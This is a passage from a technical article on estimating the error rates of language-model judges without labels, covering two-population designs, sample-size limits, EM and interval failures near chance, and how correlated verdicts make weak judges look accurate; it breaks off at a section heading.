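Hui and Walter's design replaces the third judge with a second population. Since each judge's error rates are the same in both populations, a judge's acceptance rate can differ between them only because their prevalences, π₁ and π₂, differ:

D₁ = (π₁ − π₂)J₁ and D₂ = (π₁ − π₂)J₂

The covariance between the judges is π₁(1 − π₁)J₁J₂ in the first population and π₂(1 − π₂)J₁J₂ in the second. Dividing both by D₁D₂ removes the judges' quality and leaves two numbers that depend only on the prevalences:

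r₁ = π₁(1 − π₁)/(π₁ − π₂)² and r₂ = π₂(1 − π₂)/(π₁ − π₂)²

Some algebra then gives

1/(π₁ − π₂)² = 1 + 2(r₁ + r₂) + (r₁ − r₂)²

The difference in prevalence, together with D₁ and D₂, gives J₁ and J₂, and the remaining quantities follow. The sign of the difference in prevalence depends on which class is called acceptable.

If judge 1 is at chance, D₁ and both covariances are zero, so r₁ and r₂ are 0/0. Judge 1's own rates are again known. Judge 2's acceptance rate differs between the populations, so the prevalences must differ, and a judge whose acceptance rate stays the same must then accept at the same rate whatever the truth. The only information about judge 2's quality is the product (π₁ − π₂)J₂.

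Suppose judge 2 accepts 60% of items in the first population and 40% in the second. It could be perfect, if 60% of the items in the first population and 40% in the second are right. It could accept 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, if those shares are 70% and 30%. Or it could accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, if every item in the first population is right and every item in the second is wrong. The acceptance rates show only that J₂ is at least 0.2.

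This design can also fail when both judges are good. If the two populations have the same prevalence, D₁ and D₂ are both zero and the second population adds no information. The two judges have then effectively marked one population, as judges 2 and 3 had when judge 1 contributed nothing, so sets (a), (b) and (c) all fit here too.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, adapt the design to machine-learning classifiers and give a closed-form solution that divides by a quantity they call F. They note that the method cannot be used if F is zero or complex, and suggest Simpson's paradox (a pattern that holds within groups but reverses when they are combined) as one possible explanation. Substituting the model's probabilities into their formula gives a simpler account of the zero case:

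F = ±(π₁ − π₂)J₁J₂

F is zero exactly when a judge is at chance or the prevalences are equal. The estimates in Hui and Walter's tuberculosis study imply an F of about 0.63. Replacing one of the skin tests with a judge whose J is 0.05 would reduce F to about 0.03.

The choice of populations therefore matters as much as the choice of judges. When no natural populations exist, Slote and Lee divide the data into groups with a statistical clustering method. If those groups differ in topic or style but contain similar shares of right answers, F will still be close to zero. Splitting the items at random would be worse, since both halves would have the same prevalence apart from sampling error. A third judge offers some protection, because the design still works for judges 2 and 3 when judge 1 is at chance, provided that judge 3 is informative and the prevalences differ.

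The table summarizes these cases. A "weak" judge has a J of exactly zero, and all other judges are informative. The populations differ in prevalence unless noted. The results assume unlimited data, conditional independence, and that one of the two label-swapped solutions has already been chosen. When J is small but not zero, the quantities in the last column are weakly identified.

| Design | Weak judge | Still known | Lost |
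|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, three verdicts per item | The only judge | Its acceptance rate | Prevalence and both of its error rates |
| Three judges, one population | Judge 1 | Judge 1's error rates; the others' acceptance rates; π(1 − π)J₂J₃ | Prevalence; error rates of judges 2 and 3 |
| Three judges, one population | Two or all three | The three acceptance rates | Prevalence; all error rates |
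| Four judges, one population | Judge 1 | Prevalence; all error rates | Nothing |
| Two judges, two populations | Judge 1 | Judge 1's error rates; judge 2's acceptance rates; (π₁ − π₂)J₂ | Both prevalences; judge 2's error rates |
| Two judges, two populations | Both | The two acceptance rates | Both prevalences; all error rates |
| Two judges, two populations with equal prevalence | Neither | The two acceptance rates; π(1 − π)J₁J₂ | Prevalence; all error rates |
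| Three judges, two populations | Judge 1 | Both prevalences; all error rates | Nothing |

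## How much data a weak judge demands, and what estimators return without it

The sample sizes so far came from particular formulas, but Bonald and Combes prove a lower limit on the number of items that applies to every method. When a sample falls short of this limit, the estimates that fitting programs return are wrong in recognizable ways.

### A limit on every method

Bonald and Combes's model assumes balanced classes and symmetric errors, so J is the only unknown for each judge. The difficulty of a panel depends mainly on a number they call *a*. For each judge, they take the two strongest other judges and compute the square root of the product of their J values, ignoring signs. The smallest result is *a*. Estimating a judge's J requires dividing by the covariance of two others, so *a* measures the strength of the best available pair for the judge whose best pair is weakest.

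Suppose every judge marks every item. To keep the error in every J below ε with reasonable probability, on all panels with at least a given *a*, any method needs a number of items of at least the order of

(1 − a)/(a⁴ε²)

The factor 1/ε² is usual, since halving an error normally takes four times as much data. Weak judges add a factor of 1/a⁴, which the table compares across four panels.

| J values of the judges | a | 1/a⁴, relative to the first panel |
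|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.05 | 0.2 | 256 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 65,536 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the panel with two good judges and a weak one, leaving out a good judge leaves a pair with √(0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2. With three good judges and a weak one, two good judges always remain, so the weak judge costs nothing. (Including the factor 1 − a would raise 256 to about 1,000 and 65,536 to about 310,000.)

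The proof compares two panels that produce almost the same verdicts. For example, one panel might have a perfect judge and two weak ones with J = 0.1, and the other a judge with J = 0.9 and two with J = 0.111. If acceptances are scored as +1 and rejections as −1, the covariance of two judges in this model is the product of their J values. The strong judge's covariance with each weak one is 0.1 in both panels. Only the covariance between the two weak judges differs, at 0.0100 in the first panel and 0.0123 in the second. With N items, the standard error of that covariance is about 1/√N, so it takes about 730,000 items for the difference to reach two standard errors and show whether the strong judge is perfect or wrong on one item in twenty.

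The bound is for the worst panel with a given *a*, so the table's ratios may not hold exactly for the panels it lists. A direct calculation shows that with three judges at J = 0.8, estimating each J with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 items. If one of the three has J = 0.05, reaching the same precision for the two good judges takes about 29,000 items, roughly 140 times as many. If all three have J = 0.05, it takes about 640,000 items just to get each covariance two standard errors from zero.

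When judges skip items, more items are needed, because a covariance uses only the items that both judges marked. If each judge marks a random half of the items, four times as many items are needed.

A separate part of the bound concerns the signs of the J values, which the model determines by assuming that their sum, *b*, is positive. Suppose that two judges in a panel of ten have J = 0.8, two have J = −0.8, and the other six are all slightly better than chance. The verdicts quickly show that the two strong pairs disagree, but only the six weak judges provide evidence of which pair is right. Their combined evidence reaches two standard errors after about 300 items if each has J = 0.05, and after about 7,600 if each has J = 0.01. For n judges, this part of the requirement grows as (n − 4)/(a²b²), so it does not constrain panels of three or four.

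Bonald and Combes also prove that their algorithm needs at most on the order of 1/(a⁴ε²) items to estimate the sizes of the J values, up to a logarithmic factor. The fourth power is therefore inherent to the estimation problem.

Fu and colleagues give a guarantee for their triplet method that looks much worse. For m conditionally independent sources, n items and a known prevalence, the expected error is at most a constant times

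√(m/n)/a_min⁵

where a_min is a lower bound on the J of every source, ignoring signs. Adding a source with J = 0.05 to three with J = 0.8 multiplies this guarantee by 16⁵, or about a million, although Bonald and Combes's *a* does not change at all.

The estimates themselves need not be a million times worse. Fu and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their guarantee in m and n but doesn't contain the fifth power. The guarantee also has to allow for triplets that include the weakest source, but estimates for the good sources can avoid those triplets. In their experiments, using one random set of triplets instead of averaging over all of them lowered performance by 23.8 points on average, while the best single sets did as well as the full method. The experiments did not isolate weak sources as the cause of the drop.

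### Why more items help so slowly

In standard statistical theory, the error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of items, so using a hundred times as many items cuts the error to a tenth. The standard error is approximately 1/√(N × information), where "information" is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the log-likelihood responds to a small change in a parameter. This formula breaks down when the information is zero.

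Suppose one judge marks each item three times and, for now, that the prevalence is known. With the acceptance rate fixed, J affects the verdicts only through their covariance and third moment, which vary as J² and J³. Both have zero slope at J = 0, where the judge is at chance, so a small change in J there has no first-order effect on the verdicts. In the earlier example, with a prevalence of 30% and an acceptance rate of 48%, the standard error of J is about 3.4/√N at J = 0.1 and 34/√N at J = 0.01. The standard error formula gives no finite value at J = 0.

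At J = 0, the verdicts still provide information about J². The error in J² shrinks as N^(−1/2), so the error in J shrinks only as N^(−1/4). With 10,000 items, a covariance one standard error too high makes a judge at chance appear to have a J of 0.08. With a million items, the apparent J is 0.03, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about three.

Feller, Greif and colleagues (2018), in *Principal stratification in the Twilight Zone*, prove a similar result for measurements on a continuous scale. Their model mixes two groups with normally distributed outcomes, where the groups' shares and common spread are known and only the two means are unknown. If the true gap between the means shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is of order n^(−1/4).

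The slowdown has to do with fitting more classes than the data contain. Ho and Nguyen (2015), in *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types*, show for a broad range of continuous distributions that estimates converge at a rate of n^(−1/2) when the model has the right number of components and n^(−1/4) when it has extra ones. A judge at chance accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so a two-class model has one class too many. Ho and Nguyen (2016), in *Singularity structures and impacts on parameter estimation in finite mixtures of distributions*, find rates of n^(−1/6), n^(−1/8) and slower in some continuous mixtures. They also point out that estimates can converge extremely slowly near a singular point, where the Fisher information is degenerate, even when the parameters are identifiable.

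For judges, even the N^(−1/4) rate is optimistic, because the prevalence is usually unknown. The covariance limits only the product π(1 − π)J². A judge at chance can therefore receive an estimated J of 0.5 even in a large sample, if the estimated prevalence is close enough to 0 or 1.

### Estimates stuck at chance, and estimates on the wrong side of 50%

Feller and colleagues simulated what maximum likelihood returns when two groups have similar means. They were motivated by a job-training trial in which they wanted separate results for people who would and would not enroll if offered a place, but nobody could tell the two apart in the control group. They varied the size of the smaller group, the sample size (from 50 to 5,000) and the gap between the means (from 0.25 to 1 standard deviation), and generated 1,000 data sets for each combination.

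Some estimates clustered at zero, as if there were no gap, and others had the wrong sign, with the higher group estimated as the lower one. With a gap of 0.5 and 200 observations, an estimate was about equally likely to be in the cluster at zero, have the wrong sign, or have the right sign. With a gap of 0.25, the sign was no more accurate than chance even at 5,000 observations, and an approximate formula still gives a 25% chance that an estimate falls in the cluster at zero. With a gap of 0.75 and 2,000 observations, only about 70% of estimates avoided both problems.

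Both failures come from noisy sample moments. A pile-up occurs when the sample variance is smaller than the known variance within each group, which leaves no excess variance to attribute to a gap. A sign error occurs when the sample's skew has the wrong sign. The excess variance is π(1 − π) times the squared gap, and the third moment is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) times the cubed gap, where π is one group's share. These expressions match c and t for a judge, with the gap in place of J.

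The simulation results apply to a judge only by analogy, because a judge gives binary verdicts and the prevalence is unknown. The sign error also takes a different form. Feller and colleagues know which group is larger, so the skew determines the sign of the gap, whereas for a judge assumed to be better than chance, the skew determines which class is larger.

The earlier standard errors give the corresponding probabilities for the single judge with J = 0.1, a true prevalence of 30% and three independent verdicts per item. With 1,000 items, the estimated covariance is negative in about 32% of samples, and the fit then usually returns J = 0. The third moment has the wrong sign in about 49% of samples, which puts the estimated prevalence above 50% whenever the covariance is positive. With 10,000 items, the covariance is negative in only about 7% of samples, but the third moment still has the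 wrong sign in 47%.

Estimates that avoid both problems can still be badly wrong. Suppose that, with 10,000 items, the acceptance rate and covariance are at their true values but the third moment is one standard error too high. The closed-form solution then has a sensitivity above 1, which is impossible, so a program that enforces valid probabilities ends up near a prevalence of 1% with no false rejections. If the third moment is one standard error too low, the program ends up near 99% with no false acceptances. In both cases, the judge appears to make no errors on one kind of item, although it is wrong on 45% of each kind. Feller and colleagues observed a related bias. With a true gap of 0.25 and fewer than 1,000 observations, even the estimates that were nonzero and had the right sign averaged more than twice the true gap. Such estimates tend to come from samples whose variance happened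 to be high.

In their simulations, the estimates got worse when the common spread was also unknown. For a true gap of 0.25, they clustered around 0.75 and −0.75 instead of zero, even with 5,000 observations. Splitting the data did not help by itself. In one example, with two subgroups of 500 people, both subgroup estimates were nonzero and correctly signed only 31% of the time, about half the rate for the undivided sample. The estimates were well behaved when the two group means were the same in both subgroups and the shares differed substantially, a condition similar to Hui and Walter's two-population assumption.

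### How the starting point becomes the answer

The EM algorithm adds another source of error, because it may stop long before it reaches the maximum of the likelihood. In the extreme case, the prevalence estimate never leaves its starting value. This happens when the starting values give a judge the same acceptance rate on right and wrong answers. Bayes' rule then assigns every item the starting prevalence as its probability of being right, so re-estimating the parameters returns that same prevalence, whether it was 20% or 80%, and sets both acceptance rates to μ.

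Starting EM from the majority vote avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose a judge at chance marks each item three times, accepting at random half the time. Treating the majority verdict as the truth makes the judge appear to accept 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, because each verdict helped decide the label it is checked against. EM therefore starts at J = 0.5. Once J is small, each step reduces it by only about 2J³. Even with unlimited data, the estimate is still 0.11 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 100, and it takes about 2,500 steps to reach 0.01. A program that stops when J changes by less than 0.001 would stop after about 40 steps and report a J of 0.08.

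EM can stay just as close to a poor starting point when the judge has some skill. In the example with J = 0.1 and a true prevalence of 30%, the rival solution has a prevalence of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 34%. If EM starts there with the exact verdict frequencies, its first step changes the prevalence estimate by less than 0.00001 and the false acceptance rate estimate by less than 0.0001. Many programs would treat changes this small as convergence and report the starting values.

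Dwivedi, Khamaru and colleagues (2019), in *Sharp Analysis of Expectation-Maximization for Weakly Identifiable Models*, measure how much EM slows down on mixtures of normal distributions. When the groups are well separated, the number of steps EM needs grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. When they fitted two groups to data that contained only one, with the means and the common spread both unknown, EM needed on the order of n^(3/4) steps. For a sample of 10,000, n^(3/4) is 1,000, while the natural logarithm is about 9. Even after full convergence, the estimated means were poor, with an error of order n^(−1/8). Their theorem covers EM's speed from a range of starting points, not how the result depends on the starting point, but a program that takes tiny steps and stops early will stay close to where it began.

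Running EM from several starting points and keeping the fit with the highest likelihood helps when EM stops too early or settles on a local peak. It cannot help when the wrong solution fits the sample better than the right one, which happens in nearly half of the samples in the single-judge example.

### Intervals that miss the truth

The usual 95% confidence interval can fail to show how unreliable these estimates are. It is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. This works if the log-likelihood is approximately a parabola, but near chance it can have two peaks, or a single peak at zero. In Feller and colleagues' simulations with a gap of 0.25, these intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around estimates with the wrong sign.

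The bootstrap, a common fallback, refits the model to many random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Its coverage was also far from 95% in their simulations, as was that of a variant that draws smaller subsamples. The bootstrap works only if small changes in the data cause small changes in the estimate, but here an estimate can jump from one sign to the other when the skew crosses zero.

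If the judge may be at chance, no method can give intervals for prevalence that are both short and reliable. Suppose a 95% interval must contain the true prevalence in at least 95% of samples, whatever the true parameters are. When the judge is at chance, its verdicts have the same distribution at every prevalence, so the interval must contain 10% in at least 95% of samples, and likewise 50%, 90% and every other value. Its average length must therefore be at least 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a quantity with no upper or lower limit, the same argument shows that the average length must be infinite.

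The problem remains even if J is assumed to be nonzero, because a judge close enough to chance produces practically the same samples as one at chance. With only 1,000 items, the judge in the J = 0.1 example is close enough. Pinsker's inequality shows that the probability of any outcome, such as "the interval contains 90%", differs by less than 5 percentage points between the true judge and the rival with a prevalence of 90%. If the rival is the true judge, a valid interval must contain a prevalence of 90% in at least 95% of samples, so it must also contain it in at least 90% of samples when the true prevalence is 30%. It must contain 30% in at least 95% of those samples too, so it has to stretch from 30% to 90% or further in at least 85% of them.

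Feller and colleagues obtained valid intervals by testing many possible gaps one at a time. For each gap, they simulated data and kept the gap if the observed variance and skew would not be surprising. In the job-training trial, maximum likelihood estimated the gap in the control group as 0.00, with a usual 95% interval from −0.9 to 0.9. The tests gave an interval from −1.27 to 1.27, about 40% wider. Coverage was nearly exact when the model was correct, but fell toward zero as the true distributions departed further from normal.

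### When the posterior repeats the prior

Bayesian analysis uses the data to update a prior distribution over the parameters into a posterior distribution. When very different parameter values fit the data equally well, the prior alone determines their relative posterior probabilities.

Suppose a sample in the single-judge example fixes the acceptance rate at 0.48 and the covariance at 0.0021 but provides no useful information about the third moment. With flat priors on the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, the posterior density of the prevalence is proportional to 1/√(π(1 − π)) between 0.8% and 99.1%. Its mean is about 50%, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 98%. With the same verdicts but a Beta(9, 1) prior on the prevalence, whose mean is 90%, the posterior mean becomes 92%. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, whose mean is 10%, it becomes 8%.

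Some Bayesians accept all of this but do not see it as a failure. They argue that a proper posterior shows the ignorance accurately by being wide or flat, and that the mistake is reducing it to one number. Feller and colleagues agree that sign errors are trivial on this view, because the highest peak is a poor summary of a posterior with two peaks.

The flat-prior example supports this reply, because an interval from 2% to 98% would mislead nobody. But the reply holds only if researchers report the whole interval. The posterior mean of 50% comes from the symmetry of the prior and would look like a finding if reported alone. Feller and colleagues checked posterior means and medians under a software package's mostly default priors, with 100 observations and gaps of 0.5 and 1. Both concentrated around zero and did not reliably show the sign of the gap.

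The reply is weaker when the prior is informative. With the Beta(9, 1) prior, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 71% to 99% and excludes the true value of 30%. The prior's own interval was 66% to nearly 100%, so the data hardly changed it. The posterior follows correctly from its assumptions, but a reader who sees only the posterior cannot tell that it is narrow because the analyst was confident before seeing any verdicts.

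Analysts often use priors that favor accurate judges, partly to prevent label swapping. These priors can also favor very high or very low prevalence, even if the prior on prevalence itself is flat. When the covariance c is fixed, J equals √(c/(π(1 − π))), so J is smallest when the prevalence π is 50% and grows toward either extreme.

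## Correlated verdicts that make a weak judge look accurate

When a judge near chance gives independent verdicts, the estimates of its error rates are visibly unstable. Language-model judges often repeat their own verdicts and share mistakes with one another, which hides this instability. A statistical model that assumes conditional independence attributes all of that agreement to the true labels, so it can produce a precise but falsely high estimate of the judge's accuracy.

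### A coin flip that looks like a perfect judge

Suppose a judge flips a fair coin the first time it sees an answer, then gives the same verdict every time it sees that answer again. Its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, so J = 0. But two verdicts on the same answer are always equal, so their covariance is the variance of a single verdict, c = 0.25. Acceptances and rejections are equally common, so t = 0. The closed-form solution for three independent verdicts then gives

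J = √((t/c)² + 4c) = √(0 + 1) = 1

with a prevalence of 50% and no errors of either kind. An unfair coin does just as well. If the judge accepts 70% of answers at random and always repeats itself, the solution is still J = 1, and the estimated prevalence is 70%, which is simply the acceptance rate.

Partial repetition has a smaller effect of the same kind. If a judge at chance accepts half of all answers, and its verdicts on one answer have intraclass correlation ρ, their covariance is ρ/4. If the judge repeats acceptances and rejections to the same degree, t is still zero, so the formula returns J = √ρ.

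| ρ | Estimated J | Estimated error rates (both truly 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 15% |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

Narrow confidence intervals make these wrong estimates look trustworthy. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 answers, the standard error of J is about 0.014, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.74. More answers only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

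With three verdicts per answer, the fit doesn't reveal the correlation either. Suppose a judge at chance has a different acceptance probability for each answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. It accepts 25% of answers zero times, 25% once, 25% twice and 25% three times. An independent judge with J = 0.58 and a prevalence of 50% produces the same frequencies. Five verdicts per answer would distinguish the two judges. For the judge at chance, each possible number of acceptances would occur on 16.7% of answers, while the independent judge would accept exactly four times on 20.8% of answers and exactly three times on 13.9%.

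A judge at chance can look accurate no matter how many verdicts it gives on each answer. Suppose half of the answers are long, length is unrelated to correctness, and the judge accepts 90% of long answers and 10% of short ones. Its verdicts are independent given the answer's length, so the counts match those of a judge with 10% error rates at 50% prevalence. The two classes in the fitted latent-class model are then long and short answers rather than right and wrong ones.

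### Two judges that share errors

Panels have the same weakness. Suppose half of the answers are right, judges 1 and 2 each misjudge 45% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones (J = 0.1), and judge 3 misjudges only 10% of each (J = 0.8). Suppose also that the errors of judges 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues measured among ten language-model judges, and that judge 3 errs independently.

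The truth contributes only 0.0025 to the covariance between judges 1 and 2, while their shared errors contribute 0.21 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.052. Judge 3's covariance with each of them is 0.02. The three-judge formula multiplies by the inflated covariance between judges 1 and 2 when estimating J for judge 1, and divides by it for judge 3. Even with unlimited data, the estimated J is 0.47 for the two weak judges and 0.17 for the good one. At these values, any error correlation above about 0.07 ranks the weak judges first.

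When a judge is exactly at chance, the reversal can be complete. In the earlier panel where judge 1 accepted 60% of items at random, judges 2 and 3 each accepted half of the items and agreed on 82% of them. Under conditional independence, these verdicts implied that judge 1 was at chance and the other two were informative. But all eight verdict patterns would have the same probabilities if 60% of the items were right, judge 1 were perfect, and judges 2 and 3 were both at chance with an error correlation of 0.64. The conclusion that judge 1 is the one at chance therefore depends entirely on the independence assumption.

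Adding a second population does not remove the bias that shared errors cause when estimating two judges' error rates. Suppose the prevalences are 70% and 30%, and both judges have 40% error rates, so J = 0.2. With the same error correlation of 0.21, Hui and Walter's equations return prevalences of 58% and 42%, and a J of 0.49 for each judge. The shared errors increase the covariance between the verdicts but leave the small difference in acceptance rates unchanged, so the equations can fit both only with closer prevalences and a higher J.

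### How strongly real judges repeat themselves

Zhang and Martinez, both at Google, collected 52,500 judgments to measure this correlation. Each of their seven open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. One prompt omitted the answer key, one included it, and the third included it and also asked the model to rate the item's difficulty. The answers came from VerifyBench, 150 from its balanced split and 100 from its harder one, where 24 of the 100 were right. Each combination of model, prompt and split is one of the 42 settings.

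They measured ρ separately among right and wrong answers, since mixing the two would count a judge's skill as correlation. Within each group, the variance in the share of ten verdicts that accepted an answer was 1 + 9ρ times what independent verdicts would produce. On the balanced split, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking more often barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent verdicts can never exceed 1/ρ. For the least correlated model with the answer key, doubling the queries from ten to twenty would raise that number from 1.81 to 1.89. Larger models' verdicts were not noticeably less correlated than those of smaller models.

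Zhang and Martinez then fitted the standard binomial model, which assumes that the ten verdicts are independent. In all 42 settings, its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the value from the human labels, and it underestimated the total error rate (the sum of the two error rates) by a median of 0.310. Because the total error rate is 1 − J, the model overestimated every judge's J. The verdict counts clustered at zero and ten. The binomial model can produce such counts only if the judge is very consistent, and under that model a very consistent judge is also an accurate one.

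Correlated verdicts can inflate the estimated accuracy of the weakest judges the most, since a total error rate of 0.1 can't be underestimated by more than 0.1. The smallest model with the answer key had a true J of 0.09 and a ρ of 0.885. If its acceptance probabilities follow one beta distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones, each with the model's average for that group as its mean, the closed-form solution for three verdicts gives a J of 0.94. It estimates the false acceptance rate at 5% instead of 79%, and the prevalence at 83% instead of 49%.

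### Estimating the correlation along with the error rates

Zhang and Martinez propose a correction that gives each item its own acceptance probability. These probabilities follow beta distributions (a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1), with mean Se for right answers and mean 1 − Sp for wrong answers. Verdicts on an item are independent once its acceptance probability is fixed. The resulting beta-binomial model has one more unknown, ρ, which sets how widely the probabilities spread around their means. When ρ = 0, the model reduces to the binomial model.

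If ρ is known, three verdicts per item still identify the prevalence and both error rates. If it is unknown, there are four unknowns and three verdicts supply only three proportions, so at least four verdicts are necessary. Four are not always enough. Zhang and Martinez found two judges with identical counts at four verdicts:

| | Prevalence | False acceptance | False rejection | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
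| First judge | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Second judge | 25% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

Five verdicts per item identify all four unknowns for almost every set of values if J is positive. At ρ = 1, no number of verdicts is enough, because each item supplies only one distinct verdict, as with the repeated coin flip.

A weak judge remains very hard to estimate under this model, because a slightly larger ρ affects the verdicts in almost the same way as a small J. Suppose half of the answers are right, J = 0.1, both error rates are 45% and ρ = 0.5. A judge at chance with ρ = 0.505 has the same mean, covariance and third moment. With four verdicts per answer, the two judges' probabilities for any pattern of verdicts differ by about 0.00001. Telling the judges apart would take tens of millions of answers, even if the beta distribution is exactly right. If the acceptance probabilities cluster around two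 values for a reason unrelated to correctness, as they did for the judge that preferred long answers, the beta-binomial model can still fit the clusters as if they were right and wrong answers.

On real verdicts, the correction helped mainly by widening the intervals. On the balanced split, intervals for the false acceptance rate covered the true value in 90% of settings, but their average width was 0.526, more than half the possible range. The binomial model's intervals were about a twelfth as wide. The point estimates improved too, although the new model still underestimated the total error rate in 26 of the 42 settings.

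### Small J and high correlation together

Zhang and Martinez grouped the corrected fits by the judge's true J. One of their measures is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, this is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

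| True J | Mean AUC | Mean error in prevalence | Mean error in total error rate | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.484 | 0.335 | 0.620 | 14 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.701 | 0.120 | 0.161 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.851 | 0.046 | 0.105 | 13 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.963 | 0.027 | 0.101 | 10 |

The first row combines two failures. In seven of its 14 settings, J was at or below zero, which violated the model's assumption that J is positive. The model therefore ranked right answers below wrong ones in these settings, with a mean AUC of 0.368. The other seven settings had a small positive J, and their mean AUC works out to 0.60.

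Even the corrected model made weak judges look much better than they were. The true total error rate in the first row was always above 0.8, and the model's estimates could not exceed 1, so it could overestimate by at most 0.2. Its average error of 0.62 in estimating this rate must therefore come mostly from underestimates. The prior probably contributed, because it was uniform between 0 and 1, and uninformative verdicts would leave the estimate near the prior mean of 0.5.

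These results do not separate the effect of a small J from that of correlation, because every real judge had correlated verdicts. The main simulation varies the correlation while holding J at 0.75, with 250 items, a prevalence of 30% and a total error rate of 0.25. At ρ = 0.9, the binomial model underestimated the total error rate by about 0.22, whether it had three verdicts per item or twenty. The beta-binomial model was nearly unbiased up to ρ = 0.25 with at least five verdicts per item, but at ρ = 0.9 it still underestimated the rate by about 0.19. When calculated with the answer key, ρ was above 0.7 for six of the seven real judges on the balanced split, and the correction works poorly in that range even for a good judge.

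Zhang and Martinez came closer to isolating the effect of J in a smaller simulation, which held ρ at 0.5 and used 500 items with ten verdicts each. Without labels, the root mean squared error in prevalence was 0.083 at J = 0.75, 0.318 at J = 0.20 and 0.375 at J = −0.30. At J = 0.20, the 95% intervals contained the true prevalence in only a third of samples. So at a fixed, moderate correlation, estimates are much less accurate when J is small. Zhang and Martinez did not simulate a weak judge with independent verdicts, but the earlier calculations for J = 0.1 show that estimation also fails in that case, for lack of data.

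### Whether a model can account for shared errors

For panels, one position is that a richer model can learn the dependence between judges. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) use a model from the physics of magnets in which each pair of judges has a "coupling". A positive coupling makes the two judges more likely to accept together than the true label alone would imply. The couplings are the same for right and wrong items in one version and can differ in another.

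They tested both versions, fitted without labels, on the verdicts of ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The version with separate couplings recovered the correct label for 91% of items in a relevance task, 79% in a toxicity task and 80% in a summarization task. A weighted majority vote that assumed independence reached 82%, 69% and 74%. Gains of this size suggest the judges' errors were strongly related. However, the comparison covers only the labels of individual items, so it does not show whether the model estimated any judge's error rates correctly.

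Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a panel can be informative even when every judge on it is at chance (J = 0). In their example, each judge accepts half of the items in each class. For one class, the judges decide almost independently, so the panel splits about evenly. For the other, the judges tend to agree, so a clear majority accepts or a clear majority rejects, with equal probability. With enough judges, the size of the majority identifies the class almost perfectly, although a single verdict gives no information about it. A method that assumes independence would treat every judge as useless. The proof assumes that the true model is known, and they leave open whether their fitting procedure finds it.

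A small panel does not provide enough information for this approach. With K judges, the version with separate couplings has K(K + 1) + 1 unknowns, while the verdict patterns give 2ᴷ − 1 independent proportions. Three judges give seven proportions for 13 unknowns. Five judges are the smallest panel with as many proportions as unknowns, 31 of each, but the solution still may not be unique.

Egami and Shin instead assume that observable features of the text account for the shared errors. If every model tends to err on long or ambiguous texts, a numerical representation of the text (an embedding) may capture what makes them hard. To make this assumption more plausible, they recommend choosing models from different families and varying the prompts at random. In their validation study, the method performed well even though the assumption held only approximately.

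Whether features can explain much of the dependence is an empirical question, and the evidence from one simple feature is discouraging. When Zhang and Martinez asked models to rate each item's difficulty, the ratings explained less than 15% of the excess variance in repeated verdicts for four of the six models they could compare, and at most 35% for any model. Embeddings contain far more information than a five-point rating that most models set at "easy", but rich features create another problem for a weak judge. The better they predict the true label, the closer the prevalence among similar texts comes to 0 or 1. That reduces π(1 − π), and with it the part of the judges' agreement that comes from the true labels.

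The most cautious approach assumes nothing about the dependence between judges. Unlabeled verdicts are then always consistent with every judge being at chance, because right and wrong items could produce the same verdict patterns, with all agreement coming from shared errors. Outside information has to replace the independence assumption. Egami and Shin describe work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) that allows any dependence and derives bounds on prevalence from externally calibrated restrictions, such as limits on each judge's accuracy.

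Human labels can replace the assumption too, but an unrestricted model needs many of them. For seven accept-or-reject judges, it needs a table estimating the chance that an item is right for each of 128 verdict patterns. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared such tables with simpler ways of combining seven judges, across four benchmarks and several labeling budgets. The simpler methods had a lower average error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. In artificial data where the label depended on six judges jointly, the table improved greatly once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

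For strong judges, an approximate model of dependence may be good enough. When half of the items are right, the truth contributes J²/4 to the covariance between two equally good judges. At J = 0.8 that is 0.16, the same covariance that an error correlation of 0.64 would produce between two judges at chance that accept half of the items. At J = 0.1 it is only 0.0025, which an error correlation of 0.01 would produce between the same chance judges. To be useful for the weaker pair, a model would have to estimate the error correlation to within about 0.01, and none of the studies above comes close to demonstrating that precision.

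### How often judges are near chance

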